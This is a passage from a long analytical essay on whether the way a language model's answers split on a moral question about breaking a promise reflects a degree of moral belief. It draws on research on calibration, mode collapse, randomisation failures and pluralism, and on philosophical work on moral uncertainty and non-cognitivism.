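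Other recent findings are mostly consistent with this. *Restoring Calibration for Aligned Large Language Models* (2025) found that models trained with DPO were the worst calibrated of those it compared, and that further fine-tuning could improve them. *Calibration as a First-Class Criterion in LLM Evaluation* (2026) attributes part of the problem to benchmarks that score both "I don't know" and a wrong answer as zero, which makes a confident guess the better policy. It also reports that post-trained models are more confident in an answer when it appears as their own output than when a user supplies it, whereas a credence in a proposition shouldn't depend on who stated it.

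Post-training may also make answers more sensitive to wording. *Mapping from Meaning* (2025) compared the base and chat versions of Llama 2 and found that differences between paraphrases accounted for a larger share of the variation in the chat version's answers. A frequency of 70 from a chat model may therefore reflect the proposition less, and its wording more, than the same frequency from its base model.

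Training with human feedback may only change the temperature at which a model's answer frequencies match its degrees of belief. *Language Models (Mostly) Know What They Know* (2022) reports that a model trained this way looked very miscalibrated at first, but that running it at T = 2.5 largely fixed the problem on several tests. With that adjustment, a 70/30 split at T = 1 would become about 58/42. The paper warns that heavier reinforcement learning might cause miscalibration that no change in temperature can fix.

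Finding the right temperature this way requires correct answers to compare with, which moral questions lack. *SupportCal* (2026) instead chooses a temperature that brings the trained model's probabilities closer to those of its own base model. But one temperature can't undo rewards that differ from question to question. The three trained models at β = 0.1 in the table above all answer 70/30. Returning to the base model's split takes T = 1 for the model that started at 70/30, T = 0.39 for the one that started at 90/10, and an infinite temperature for the one that started at 50/50. A temperature that works for trivia questions could therefore be wrong for questions about promises.

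Even perfect calibration in a base model would not guarantee good moral judgment. Nakkiran and colleagues expect their result to hold where the test resembles the training text, but not on questions about common misconceptions, where the usual answer is false. People mostly write true answers to trivia questions, but if they often write false things about promises, a base model could predict text very well and still judge poorly what is wrong.

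### How much variety survives?

If post-training removes the variation altogether, miscalibration matters less. Jang, Kim and Lee (2026), in *Instruction-Tuned Language Models Cannot Sample from Distributions They Can Describe*, asked GPT-4o to choose between A and B so that A came up 70 per cent of the time. It chose A in all 200 runs. When they swapped the percentages, it switched to B, so it was responding to the instruction but not producing the requested mixture. When they asked it to describe the distribution in a single reply, it correctly gave 0.70 and 0.30.

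On some of their tasks, the logits of the top two answers differed by more than 14. To get a 70/30 split from a gap of that size, a user would need a temperature of about 17, but the service allowed at most 2. In these cases, the probabilities at a temperature of 1 contain almost no usable information about the 70/30 split that the model could state in words.

Jang and colleagues then compared base models with their post-trained versions on five target distributions. They measured error by *total variation distance*, which for two options is the difference between the share the experimenter asked for and the share the model produced. The average error rose from 0.19 to 0.34 for a Llama model, from 0.20 to 0.45 for a Mistral model and from 0.20 to 0.54 for a Qwen model. In the OLMo-2 family, whose developers have released every stage, the error rose from 0.236 in the base model to 0.321 after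 supervised fine-tuning, 0.411 after DPO and 0.442 after reinforcement learning with checkable rewards.

Supervised fine-tuning already raised the error, so reinforcement learning can't be the only cause. More training doesn't seem to raise the error by itself, since a Qwen model trained on trillions more tokens, but not to follow instructions, sampled about as well as the original. But post-training lowered the error in one case that matters for the promise example. On a 70/30 target with two options, the post-trained Llama was off by 0.02, while its base model was off by 0.15.

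Following an instruction to randomise is also a different task from answering a question one is unsure about. Jang and colleagues ran a test closer to the promise example. They gave GPT-4o descriptions of survey respondents and had it answer opinion questions in their place. They ran each combination of respondent and question 50 times, and for 57 per cent of the combinations GPT-4o gave the same answer every time.

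Studies of reinforcement learning suggest that some loss of variety is hard to avoid. In the experiments of *Scaling Up RL* (2025), variety fell sharply early in training unless the researchers took steps to prevent it, and a small KL penalty helped. *Benefits and Pitfalls of Reinforcement Learning for Language Model Planning* (2025) finds that such a penalty keeps some of the base model's variety but lowers training accuracy. However, GX-Chen, Prakash and colleagues (2026) show in *KL-Regularized Reinforcement Learning is Designed to Mode Collapse* that the penalty doesn't preserve variety at every strength. Small differences in reward become exponentially large differences in probability, so a penalty strength (β) of 0.001 effectively leaves a single answer. They conclude that the training objective itself causes the collapse, whichever algorithm is used.

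As a remedy, GX-Chen and colleagues propose raising the rewards of good but unlikely answers until the best policy gives all good answers the same probability. If a developer applied this method to the promise question and counted both "yes" and "no" as good answers, training would push the model toward a 50/50 split, whatever the base model's split was. That even split would come from the developer's design decision, so it wouldn't be evidence that the model has a credence of 0.5.

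*Fine-Tuning Fixes Mode Collapse and Over-Dispersion in LLMs* (2026) reports that some models, on some data, give more varied answers than those they are supposed to match. The size and direction of post-training's effect on variety therefore have to be measured for each model. If a post-trained model splits 70/30, we can't assume that it was less certain or more certain before post-training.

### When the model reasons first

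When a model reasons before answering, the probability of its final word can differ from how often it gives that answer, although the two are the same for one-word answers. If 70 per cent of reasoning traces lead to a firm yes and the rest to a firm no, the probability of "yes" might be 0.99 at the end of some traces and 0.01 at the end of others, without ever being near 0.7.

The near-certainty at the end comes largely from the trace. *On Language Drift during RLVR Post-Training* (2026) collected 128 traces with their answers and replaced each trace with others of similar length that the model had written for different questions. The probability of the original answer fell on average in every model tested, so the final answer depended on the trace's content and not just on the extra computation.

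*The Cost of Reasoning* (2026) describes a similar effect in models that answer questions about images. The researchers had a model reason and answer several times in one conversation, with its earlier attempts still in the context. After a single round, the probability of its answer rose almost to 1, although the model had not become more accurate. They argue that a single trace has a weaker form of the same effect if it builds towards a conclusion, even if it never states the answer. A probability of 0.99 on the final word may therefore measure how well "yes" fits the preceding paragraphs. Similarly, a woman who has just written a page arguing that it would be wrong to stay with the stranger will find it natural to end with "so it's wrong", even if she had doubts when she started and might have them again tomorrow.

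The answer frequency avoids this problem because it covers many traces, but it is an imperfect measure of confidence too. Nakkiran and colleagues found that reasoning before answering worsened calibration even in base models. Their theory predicts this, because a model has no reliable estimate of how its answers will be distributed until it has worked through the problem. On school mathematics, the most common answer across traces was almost always correct but had only a weak plurality, so its share of the runs would have been too low an estimate of the model's confidence. Post-trained models that reasoned first were also underconfident on those problems, but they were overconfident on harder ones.

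Temperature also has a less predictable effect on answers that follow a reasoning trace than on one-word answers. Suppose 40 per cent of traces begin with the friend's trust and always end in yes, while 60 per cent begin with the stranger's trouble and end in yes half the time. The frequency of yes is then 0.4 + 0.6 × 0.5 = 70 per cent. If the two openings are single tokens and we halve the temperature for that choice alone, 69 per cent of traces begin with the stranger's trouble, and the frequency of yes falls to 65 per cent. In a one-word answer, halving the temperature would have raised it from 70 to 84 per cent. Halving the temperature for only the final word of a trace would hardly matter, since that word is close to certain by then.

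Researchers can measure how a verdict develops within a trace. *Learning When to Sample* (2026) calculates the probability of each possible answer after every sentence, and describes the results as the model's "evolving beliefs". On the promise question, the probability might start near 0.7 and move towards 0 or 1 as the reasoning comes to favour one answer. The starting value would be the better candidate for the model's opinion before reflection, and the final values would be better candidates for its opinions after particular lines of thought. A person forming a considered credence would normally take all those lines of thought into account, whereas a single trace might not include them all.

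Counting answers over many traces doesn't remove the influence of the training constant β. If the reward depends only on the verdict, the optimum multiplies the probability of every trace that ends in yes by the same factor relative to those that end in no, so the odds formula applies to the total over all traces as well as to a one-word answer. For a model that starts at even odds, with a reward gap of 0.085, changing β from 0.1 to 0.05 would still turn a 70/30 split into about 85/15, and the model could sound equally sure at the end of each trace under either value.

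## Is the model uncertain, choosing at random, or speaking for many people?

Training can give a model a 70/30 split on the promise question for reasons that have little to do with promises. But if the split is a mixed strategy, there should be some benefit to varying the answer. Game theorists have studied when varying is beneficial, and they disagree about what it means for a player to use a mixed strategy.

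### Three accounts of a mixed strategy

In the game of matching pennies, Ann and Bob each lay a coin on the table. If the faces match, Ann wins a dollar from Bob, and otherwise Bob wins a dollar from Ann. If either player has a predictable habit, the other can exploit it. If both toss their coins, neither can gain by being the only one to change strategy. A set of strategies with this property is called a *Nash equilibrium*.

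On the literal account, Ann leaves her choice to chance. Zollman (2020), in *On the normative status of mixed strategies*, points out that she has no positive reason to do so. If Bob is tossing a fair coin, heads, tails and every mixture of the two are equally good for Ann. Someone who maximises expected utility will mix two options only if she is indifferent between them. If a model were certain that breaking the promise is wrong, and aimed only to answer correctly, it would not be indifferent between yes and no.

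In 1973 the economist John Harsanyi showed that play can look random even if nobody randomises. In Zollman's example, each player gets a small bonus for choosing heads. The bonus changes from game to game, and the other player can't see it. If each bonus is equally likely to be anywhere between −10 and 20 cents, then in equilibrium Ann chooses heads whenever hers is above about 4.6 cents, or in 51 per cent of games. Bob chooses heads whenever his is above about 5.3 cents, or in 49 per cent. Each always has a definite reason for choosing, but their choices look like coin tosses to each other. As the bonuses shrink towards zero, both frequencies approach 50 per cent. Game theorists call this result *purification*.

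Purification could describe a model that reasons before it answers. If the model's reasoning happens to start with the friend's trust, that may be enough to change the verdict, as single sentences did in the hiring decisions that Macar and colleagues studied. The figure of 70 would then measure how often such small differences lead to yes. But purification can't explain a split in one-word answers. Apart from rounding errors, the network makes the same calculation in all 100 runs, so nothing in that calculation could explain why the answers differ.

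A third account, which owes much to the game theorist Robert Aumann, holds that each player chooses a definite action and that the probabilities in the mixture describe the other players' uncertainty about that choice. *Epistemic Conditions for Nash Equilibrium* (Aumann and Brandenburger, 1995) takes this view and proves that if two players know the game, know that both are rational and know what each expects of the other, those expectations form a Nash equilibrium. On this account, the 0.7 in the promise example is a real credence, but it belongs to the experimenter and concerns the model's next answer, not the ethics of promises. It is how confident someone who has seen the count should be that the next answer will be yes.

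### Why would anyone randomise a moral answer?

The argument for maximising is also the standard argument against randomising, because mixing in a worse option lowers the expected payoff. Icard (2019) argues in *Why Be Random?* that there are still two good reasons to randomise. The first is lack of time. A footballer taking a penalty doesn't have time to work out a better plan than kicking unpredictably, so she should do that.

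The second reason is limited memory. Icard imagines a driver who will pass 35 stop signs. Each time she drives through without stopping, she has a 10 per cent chance of a ticket costing 20 units. Stopping K times costs 1.1^K units, because the wear on the car compounds. Her best plan is to stop 32 times and drive through three times, at an expected cost of 27.1. But she can't follow this plan if she can't remember what she did at earlier signs. Always stopping costs 28.1 and never stopping has an expected cost of 71, while driving through each sign with probability 0.1 has an expected cost of 27.4. Randomising is better than either fixed rule because it brings her close to the best plan without requiring memory.

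The runs of a language model are in a similar position, since no run has access to the others' answers. If a developer wanted 70% of all users to get a yes and 30% a no, a simple method would be to give each run a 0.7 chance of answering yes. This would serve an aim about the whole collection of answers, but it wouldn't make a single run more likely to give its own user the correct answer.

Someone may choose at random to be fair, without having any moral doubts. In Zollman's example, a father who can attend either his daughter's softball game or his son's concert may toss a coin to give both children an equal chance, even if he is certain that their claims are equal. Someone who was certain that the friend and the stranger had equal claims might likewise toss a coin to decide whom to help. But if we asked her whether it would be wrong to break the promise, she would say no every time, because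 she thinks either choice is permissible. Fairness can therefore explain why a model's advice or actions vary, but not why its answers to a question about what is wrong vary.

*Values that are hard to compare.* Zollman also discusses a traveller who can't say how much his career should count against his family. Suppose that keeping the promise is worth 1 if only loyalty matters and 0 if only the stranger's trouble matters, and that helping the stranger is worth the reverse. If every weighting of the two values seems reasonable, each option has a worst case of 0. Tossing a fair coin has an expected value of 0.5 under every weighting, so a cautious rule that compares worst cases recommends it. But once the coin has landed, the person is left with an option whose worst case is 0, and the same rule would require her to toss again. The rule also favours a fair coin over the 70/30 toss in our example,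 which has a worst case of only 0.3.

If two answers are exactly equally good, decision theory permits choosing between them at random with any probabilities, including 70/30, but doesn't require randomising. Icard cites research by Gideon Keren and Karl Teigen, who found that people are reluctant to leave a choice to chance when the outcomes are significant and morally charged, even if the options seem equally good. Some philosophers recommend randomising in proportion to one's credence in rival moral theories, but that assumes the agent has moral credences.

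### Can language models randomise on request?

Even a model with a good reason to mix its answers might be unable to. Jang and colleagues' GPT-4o could describe a 70/30 mixture but couldn't produce one. *Failure to Mix* (Yang and Zhang, 2025) reports similar behaviour in eight models that were asked to answer "1" with a stated probability and "0" otherwise. When the stated probability was 45 per cent, Gemini 2.5 Pro answered "1" in 2 of 100 calls. Its rate of answering "1" jumped from near 0 to near 100 per cent as the stated probability passed 50 per cent, and setting the temperature to 2 made essentially no difference.

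The models also failed when they had worked out the mixture themselves. In one task, a fragment of RNA matched two genes equally well. Another 1,000 fragments had matched only gene A, and 1,500 only gene B. The model had to assign the fragment to one gene so that the final totals would reflect the genes' true activity. All five models that Yang and Zhang tested on this problem calculated that they should answer A 40 per cent of the time, but they almost never did.

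Larger studies have found that the problem is widespread. *Large Language Models Are Bad Dice Players* (Zhao, Du and Wang, 2026) asked eleven models to sample from 15 distributions, including flips of a coin with a 0.7 chance of heads. With 1,000 separate calls per distribution, ten of the models failed on all 15. *UnpredictaBench* (Abaskohi, Dabiriaghdam and colleagues, 2026) tested models on 448 problems, with 100 samples for each. No model matched the target on more than 40 per cent of the problems. GPT-5.4 matched it on about 15 per cent, slightly less than the far smaller Qwen-3.5-2B.

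Some of these failures could be fairly mild. With 1,000 draws and the 1 per cent significance level that Zhao and colleagues used, a coin meant to land heads 70 per cent of the time fails if its observed rate is off by more than about four percentage points. The jump at one half that Yang and Zhang observed is stronger evidence against deliberate mixing, because a model that does this can't produce even a rough 70/30 split on purpose.

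A model that can run code can get around the problem by calling a random number generator. One prompt in *Mutual Debiasing via Dual-Seed Comparison for Probabilistic Sampling in Large Language Models* (2026) instructs the model to write an arbitrary string of 16 characters first and use it as a seed for any random choice. The randomness in sampling the string can then carry over to the answer. If a model used either method on the promise question, its output or reasoning trace should contain a seed, a call to a program, or at least a plan to vary the verdict. If 100 traces contain none of these, the model is probably not randomising deliberately.

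The model could still have learned to randomise. In an experiment by Armando Machado that Icard describes, pigeons pecked a left or a right key and earned more food the more evenly they produced all possible short sequences. For sequences of two pecks, they could learn the ideal pattern of repeating left, left, right, right. For sequences of three, the ideal pattern is eight pecks long, and no pigeon found it. Almost all of them ended up pecking in a way that statistical tests couldn't distinguish from chance. People produce poor random sequences when asked for them, but do much better when playing a competitive game for money.

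If a model fails to randomise on request, that is therefore stronger evidence against a chosen mixture than against a learned one. But a learned mixture that serves no purpose of the model's own is hard to distinguish from an artefact of decoding. The main difference would be that, with a learned mixture, post-training had rewarded the spread of answers itself. An experimenter who only counts answers can't know whether this happened, though the developer may.

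### The split as a record of disagreement

A split in the model's answers may reproduce disagreement among the people who wrote the training text, rather than reflect uncertainty, a mixed strategy or an artefact of decoding. Suppose 70 per cent of writers firmly believe that it is wrong to break a promise to help a stranger, and 30 per cent firmly believe that it isn't. A model that predicts their text well will give "yes" a probability of about 0.7, although none of the writers has any doubt.

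In a 2023 paper on role play, Murray Shanahan and colleagues compare a chatbot to an actor who keeps open every character that fits the conversation so far. For example, suppose a user plays Twenty Questions with a chatbot that claims to have picked an object. If the user regenerates the final reply, it may name a different object that also fits all the earlier answers, so the chatbot had never picked one. Likewise, on the promise question, whether the model plays a strict promise-keeper or a more easygoing friend might not be settled until it produces its first words.

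Some researchers want models to reflect the range of human opinion. In 2024, Taylor Sorensen and colleagues distinguished three ways of doing so. A model could set out all the reasonable answers in one reply, or adopt a particular perspective on request. It could also give each answer as often as people in a certain population would, which they call distributional pluralism. By this standard, a 70/30 split is a success if the population is split 70/30, regardless of the model's own opinion. They also found evidence that post-training makes models worse at matching human distributions.

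A model's repeated answers are a poor record of disagreement among people. Dillion, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *LLMs Can Better Capture Human Judgments*, had 727 people in the United States rate the morality of short scenarios from −4 to 4. They asked four models to rate each of 144 scenarios 500 times at a temperature of 1. They also asked the models to estimate the human responses directly, for example by stating the average and the spread, or the share of people who would choose each rating. The direct estimates were generally closer to the human distributions than the repeated ratings were. The same was true for an international survey on family values, even though the repeated prompt there told the model to answer as one randomly selected participant.

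The best way of asking varied between models, and GPT-3.5 and Qwen-3-32B were poor at stating the share for each rating. But the overall result makes it hard to treat answer counts from post-trained models as a poll, because these models have information about human disagreement that their repeated answers don't convey. A 70/30 split in a model's answers could correspond to a 90/10 or 50/50 split among people. Treating answer counts as a population's views is more plausible for base models, which developers train only to predict what people write.

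A model's stated confidence in a moral judgement, such as "I am 70 per cent sure", may also partly reflect how divided people are. GPT-5 gave lower confidence in its moral ratings for scenarios on which people disagreed more, with a correlation of −0.44 between its confidence and the spread of human ratings. Its confidence had almost no correlation (−0.02) with how far its rating was from the human average. This doesn't show that its confidence was misplaced, because the human average isn't the moral truth.

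The population reading and the epistemic reading can both be true. If 70 per cent of thoughtful people think an act is wrong, that could be a good reason to have a credence of 0.7 that it is wrong. To separate the two readings, an experimenter could give the model a strong argument that few people have heard. The argument should change a credence but hardly affect an estimate of what most people say. The experimenter could also report a new survey in which only 40 per cent called the act wrong. An estimate of public opinion should then move most of the way to 40 per cent, but a credence should move only to the extent that the model treats majority opinion as evidence about morality.

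### Whose belief would it be?

If a 70/30 split reflects a belief, that belief could belong to the network's weights, the character the model plays, or a single run.

The weights are the only one of these that stays the same across all 100 runs. They also determine the probability of 0.7, which may be a reason to attribute a credence to them. But weights do nothing until someone runs the model, and they can produce many characters with incompatible opinions. A prompt that asks for a ruthless negotiator, for example, would give a different split. If the weights had a credence for each character, it would be unclear which one was the weights' own.

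A character is a better candidate, because we can ask what it believes much as we ask about a person. Post-training gives most models one main character, the assistant. But if the assistant is supposed to be a single, stable character, a 70/30 split in its answers is puzzling. An actor who played Hamlet as a believer in ghosts on seven nights and as a sceptic on three would be playing Hamlet in two ways, not showing that Hamlet had a credence of 0.7 in ghosts. To portray an unsure Hamlet, he would have to hesitate every night.

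How to interpret a single run depends on whether the model reasons before answering. When it answers in one word, every run does the same calculation and gives "yes" a probability of 0.7 before sampling. If that probability is a credence, each of the 100 runs has it, including the 30 that output "no". When the model writes out its reasoning first, the runs diverge and can end in opposite verdicts, so they are more like the short-lived agents that Goldstein and Levinstein describe.

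A functionalist has a reason to attribute a credence to the character or the run rather than to the weights. A credence is supposed to combine with the believer's other beliefs and desires, and this happens within a run, as the character gives advice or draws conclusions. Answer frequencies across runs could still be evidence of a credence, but only if the same credence operates within each run.

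### Putting one answer before the next

We can investigate the source of the split by putting a first answer into the prompt and seeing whether it changes the second. If answers come from a process with a known 70 per cent chance of yes, a first yes adds no information, and the chance of a second yes is still 0.7. If there is a single correct answer and the first yes reveals it, the second yes is certain.

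In cases between these, the rate of yeses is itself uncertain. Statisticians often describe this uncertainty with a *Beta distribution*. Beta(0.7, 0.3) has an average of 0.7 and is densest near 0 and 1. After one yes, the expected rate becomes (0.7 + 1)/(0.7 + 0.3 + 1) = 0.85.

Johnson, Tarlow and colleagues (2024), in *Experts Don't Cheat*, turned this idea into a training method. They compare the model to a student who can look at somebody else's answer. An expert gains nothing by looking, but a student who doesn't know the subject does. They train a model on pairs of independent answers to the same question, so that it learns to use the first answer whenever this improves its prediction of the second. They then measure how much the model "cheats":

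V = P(yes) × [P(second yes, given first yes) − P(yes)]

If the model is well calibrated on pairs, V is the variance of the true rate around the model's estimate, given what the model can tell about the question:

| Where the answers come from | Chance of a second yes | V |
|---|---|---|
| A known 70 per cent chance | 0.70 | 0 |
| An uncertain rate, Beta(0.7, 0.3) | 0.85 | 0.105 |
| One fixed answer, unknown until the first yes | 1.00 | 0.21 |

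Johnson and colleagues tested the method on ambiguous images, artificial language data and a navigation task, and found that it gave more accurate estimates of what the models didn't know than existing techniques did. But most language models haven't been trained this way. In 2024 Yasin Abbasi Yadkori and colleagues applied a similar idea to ordinary models by writing earlier answers into the prompt. They reasoned that correct answers to a question should be independent of one another, so a model lacks knowledge if its later answers depend heavily on its earlier ones. The model still favoured London as the capital of the United Kingdom after the prompt had repeatedly suggested Paris. Repeating an answer shifted the model's responses much more easily on questions it knew less about.

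The test is harder to interpret for moral questions. Johnson and colleagues' method measures how well a model knows the process that produces the answers. If the answers come from people, a model that knows that 70 per cent of them say yes does not need to cheat, so V is 0. The model could still be completely uncertain which side is right.

The source of the first answer also matters. Suppose a model has a credence of 0.7 that breaking the promise is wrong, and we tell it in the prompt that an earlier run of the same model, drawn at random, said yes. Its credence should stay near 0.7, because the earlier run had the same information and its answer is hardly evidence about promises. If we instead tell the model that a panel of careful judges concluded yes after long discussion, its credence should rise. The chance of a second yes should reach 1 only if the model treats the first answer as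 settling the question.

### Copying, deferring and balancing

Language models often repeat what is in their context, whether or not they have learned anything from it. Suppose a model copies its previous answer half the time and otherwise answers afresh, saying yes with probability 0.7. After a yes, it says yes again with probability 0.5 + 0.5 × 0.7 = 0.85, the same figure as for the uncertain rate in the table. After a first no, both models say no again with probability 0.65. A single pair of answers therefore can't distinguish this copier from a model that is learning about an unknown rate.

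Longer sequences can help distinguish the learner from the copier. After a yes and a no, in either order, the learner with the Beta distribution gives yes as its third answer with probability (0.7 + 1)/3 = 0.57. The copier's probability is 0.35 if the no came last and 0.85 if the yes did. But a model that copies a randomly chosen earlier answer can match the learner at every step if, with k answers in the prompt, it answers afresh with probability 1/(k + 1). An experimenter who looked only at sequences of yes and no could not tell this model from the learner.

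Control questions are more useful. If the prompt says that a fair coin has just landed heads, the model's probability of heads on the next toss should stay at one half. If it rises to 0.7, some of the shift on the promise question is probably copying too. The experimenter can also vary the source of the first answer. If the model is copying, the shift should be about as large for an earlier random run as for the panel of judges. The shift may be largest for an answer from the user if the model defers to people, even when the user has no special knowledge of ethics.

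Models can also shift in the opposite direction. When Yang and Zhang asked for two random answers in one reply, with a 49 per cent chance of "1" each time, the first was almost always "0" and the second almost always "1". The models seemed to be balancing their answers. With ten answers per reply and a 15 per cent chance of "1", most models gave exactly one "1" far more often than the roughly 35 per cent expected from real random draws. If a model treats the promise question as a request for a varied set of answers, a first yes could make a second yes less likely, and that drop would not be evidence of what the model believes.

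On the population reading, the model's probability of yes should depend on whose answer the prompt asks for. If the prompt says that one person has answered yes and asks what the same person would say a minute later, the probability of yes should be close to 1. If it asks what another person drawn at random from a population known to be split 70/30 would say, the probability should stay near 0.7. A model that gives both probabilities has information about how opinions are distributed among people, but it may or may not use that information when asked directly whether an act is wrong.

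### Ignorance and chance are hard to separate

All these tests assume we can separate epistemic uncertainty from aleatoric uncertainty. The engineers Armen Der Kiureghian and Ove Ditlevsen argued in 2009 that the distinction is clear only within a chosen model of the situation. A spectator may treat a coin toss as chance, but someone who could measure the coin's spin and speed precisely would attribute the spectator's uncertainty to ignorance. Johnson and colleagues' definition is also relative, because it depends on which questions the model can tell apart. A model may predict heads with probability 0.5 because it has learned that a coin is fair, or because it can't distinguish coins biased towards heads from coins biased towards tails.

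Sampling in a language model has the same ambiguity. A computer usually draws tokens with a random number generator that starts from a seed. Someone who knew the seed and could repeat the calculation exactly could predict all 100 answers. The 70/30 split is a matter of chance only if the description of the process leaves out the seed.

With moral questions, the distinction also depends on what moral disagreement is. If there is one correct answer about the promise, either the 70 per cent or the 30 per cent are mistaken, and better knowledge could in principle bring them together. If what is wrong varies between communities, both groups may be right about their own communities, and some of the disagreement would remain no matter how much everyone knew. An experimenter can avoid taking sides by reporting whether a moral argument, a survey, an earlier answer or just a new random seed changes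 the split.

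## What more does a degree of moral belief require?

If good moral arguments shift the model's 70/30 split on the promise question, while new surveys and earlier answers hardly affect it, an experimenter has some reason to think that the split reflects the model's view of promises. For a factual question, the experimenter would next check calibration, but moral questions have no agreed answer key.

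If a model splits 70/30 on each of 1,000 moral questions, a grader who thinks only consequences matter might accept its majority answer on 700 of them, while a grader who thinks promises matter for their own sake might accept it on 450. The model would be well calibrated by the first grader's standard and overconfident by the second's. Nearly everyone agrees on some moral questions, such as whether it is wrong to torture people for fun. But a model will presumably answer those the same way in every run, so they can't show whether its 70/30 splits are well calibrated.

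Some philosophers doubt that middling probabilities make sense for moral claims. In *Decision making under moral uncertainty*, Sepielli (2018) counts this among the most serious worries about treating moral uncertainty like factual uncertainty. Since basic moral principles presumably could not have been otherwise, it seems odd to give one a 70 per cent chance. In *Moral Uncertainty*, MacAskill, Bykvist and Ord (2020) reply that the 1,000th digit of π could not have been different either, but someone who hasn't worked it out should have a credence of 0.1 that it is a 7, and should pay up to 10 cents for a ticket that pays $1 if it is.

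The π example shows that credences in necessary truths can be reasonable. Anyone can look up thousands of digits of π and find that about a tenth of them are 7s, but moral questions have no such answer key. A model could still have moral credences, since even a badly calibrated credence is a credence. To tell whether it does, we have to rely more on what causes the split in its answers and on what else changes with it.

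### Wavering without doubt

People can waver over a moral question because of vagueness rather than doubt about the answer. Someone who can see every hair on a man's head may still be unable to say whether he is bald. Ridge (2018), in *Normative certitude for expressivists*, follows the philosopher Stephen Schiffer in distinguishing this from uncertainty. The person doesn't think she is missing a fact or expect further investigation to help.

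If the woman in our example had told her friend only "I'll probably come round", her remark would be a borderline case of a promise, and a model's answers might split 70/30 for that reason. An experimenter could check by changing the story so that she explicitly promised to come. The split should then disappear if it was due to vagueness, but not if it was due to doubt about the morality of promises.

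A real tie between the friend's and the stranger's claims could split only the answers about which of the two the woman should help. A small extra reason to help the friend should then lead the model to answer in every run that she should help the friend. If the split came instead from a credence of 0.7 that she should help the friend, the same small reason should hardly change how often the model gives each answer.

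People can also be torn between two options. In *Attitudinal Ambivalence*, Makins (2021) discusses a student of Jean-Paul Sartre's who had to choose during the Second World War between joining the Free French Forces and staying with his mother. The student felt he had reasons to do both, and Makins thinks "torn" describes him better than "uncertain". He calls this state *ambivalence*, which means having reasons for two options that exclude each other. It is greater when the reasons are stronger and more closely balanced.

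Psychologists long measured attitudes on a single scale from negative to positive, which gives a person with two strong, opposing feelings the same score as a person with no feelings. In 1972 K. J. Kaplan proposed measuring the positive and negative sides separately. Counting a model's yes and no answers has the same defect as the single scale. An experimenter could adapt Kaplan's method by asking the model in one set of runs how strong the case for the friend is, and in another set how strong the case for the stranger is.

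### Certitude, importance and robustness

Even if the split does come from doubt, a moral judgment has several features that come in degrees. The philosopher Michael Smith distinguished three in his 2002 essay *Evaluation, Uncertainty, and Motivation*. *Certitude* is how confident a person is in the judgment, which we have been calling moral credence. *Importance* is how good or bad the person thinks the thing is. Makins, for example, is equally confident that lying is wrong and that torturing an innocent person is wrong, but he thinks torture is much worse. *Robustness* is how stable the person's confidence is as she reflects and learns more.

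Suppose three people consider whether it would be wrong to break the promise:

| Person | Credence that it is wrong | How bad it is, if wrong | Credence after a good counterargument |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ana | 0.7 | A minor lapse | 0.65 |
| Ben | 0.7 | A serious betrayal | 0.65 |
| Cleo | 0.7 | A minor lapse | 0.30 |

If Ana, Ben and Cleo each said yes at a rate that matched their credence of 0.7, all three would say yes 70 times in 100. We couldn't tell from the count that Ben thinks much more is at stake than Ana does, or that Cleo is about to change her mind.

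The count might not measure certitude at all. Suppose we ask a model 100 times whether each of three acts is wrong, and it says yes 100 times about torture, 70 times about breaking the promise and 20 times about a white lie. These figures could show how confident it is that each act is wrong or, if it tends to avoid the word "wrong" for minor faults, how serious it takes each wrong to be. To test this, we could ask whether breaking the promise is wrong *even slightly*. The count should rise towards 100 if the 70 measured seriousness, and stay at 70 if it measured confidence that the act is wrong at all.

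An experimenter can detect robustness only by giving the model new arguments and measuring the frequency again. Robustness doesn't simply follow from certitude. MacAskill and colleagues describe someone who is very confident in her moral opinions but changes them depending on which newspaper she reads. They also imagine someone whose low credence that insects have moral rights becomes more robust but otherwise stays the same as she learns more. These cases are a problem for the idea, which Hofweber and colleagues accept, that a credence closer to 1 is harder to give up.

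Certitude and importance both affect what it makes sense to do. Discussing Smith in *Non-Cognitivism and the Dimensions of Evaluative Judgement*, Lenman (2003) explains that great confidence about a minor matter sometimes outweighs faint confidence about a grave one, and sometimes the reverse. A system with moral credences should therefore be able to distinguish certitude from importance when it gives advice.

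### If moral judgments are not beliefs

So far we have assumed *cognitivism*, the view that moral judgments are beliefs. *Non-cognitivists* think moral judgments are desires or similar attitudes, such as disapproval. Most non-cognitivists are *expressivists*, who hold that a moral sentence gets its meaning from the attitude that people conventionally use it to express. On the simplest version, to judge that breaking the promise is wrong is just to be against breaking it.

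Smith used his three features to argue against this view. Desires vary in strength and stability. A desire's stability could account for robustness, but its strength can't account for both certitude and importance, because these vary independently. For example, someone might be fairly unsure that an autonomous life has great value and very sure that bodily pleasure has moderate value. Krister Bykvist and Jonas Olson developed the challenge in a 2009 paper, and MacAskill and colleagues draw on that work.

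Lenman replies by adding a belief about what an improved version of the woman, perhaps a cleverer and fully informed one, would want her to do. On his account, this is what she is wondering about when she wonders whether it is wrong to stay with the stranger. Certitude is her confidence about what her improved self would want, and importance is how strongly she thinks that self would want it. MacAskill and colleagues object that this covers only uncertainty about a matter of fact. She could know what her improved self would want and still doubt that doing it would be right.

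In 2007 Ridge tried to fill this gap by including the strength of a person's desire to follow such an adviser, relative to her other desires. Bykvist and Olson objected that, on this account, falling in love would make people less sure of all their moral judgments, since a strong new desire makes every other desire relatively weaker. Ridge has since abandoned the account.

Sepielli (2012), in *Normative uncertainty for non-cognitivists*, argues that some versions of non-cognitivism can meet Smith's challenge. His own proposal uses two attitudes, as does Julia Staffel's from 2019. One is blame, and the other is what Mark Schroeder calls *being for* something. To think that an act is wrong is to be for blaming people for it. Certitude is how strongly one is for this, and importance is how severe the blame is. Someone who is certain that not paying taxes is a minor wrong is strongly for blaming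 it mildly.

MacAskill and colleagues, drawing on Bykvist and Olson's *Against the Being For Account of Normative Certitude*, object that depression can weaken all such attitudes without making a person less sure that charity work is right. They also ask what could correspond to a credence of 1, since desires have no obvious maximum. Sepielli sets the maximum at the degree to which a person is for *blaming or not blaming*. But then anyone less than certain would have to prefer "blaming or not blaming" to blaming, and it is hard to see what that preference would be.

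Makins thinks that ordinary desires are enough for a degree of moral belief, because moral doubt is ambivalence. The more a person's desires conflict, the less confident she is in her judgment. This account fits Sartre's student well, but not someone who is 60 per cent confident of utilitarianism, the theory that we should maximise total well-being, and 40 per cent confident of a rival. Makins accepts this and replies that hardly anyone except moral philosophers thinks in such terms.

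John Eriksson and Ragnar Francén Olinder instead compared much moral doubt to hesitation over borderline cases. Ridge objects that people agonise over whether to reveal a friend's infidelity, but not over whether to call a man bald. Bykvist and Olson argue in *Non-Cognitivism and Fundamental Moral Certitude* (2017) that Eriksson and Francén Olinder's account has the same problem as its predecessors.

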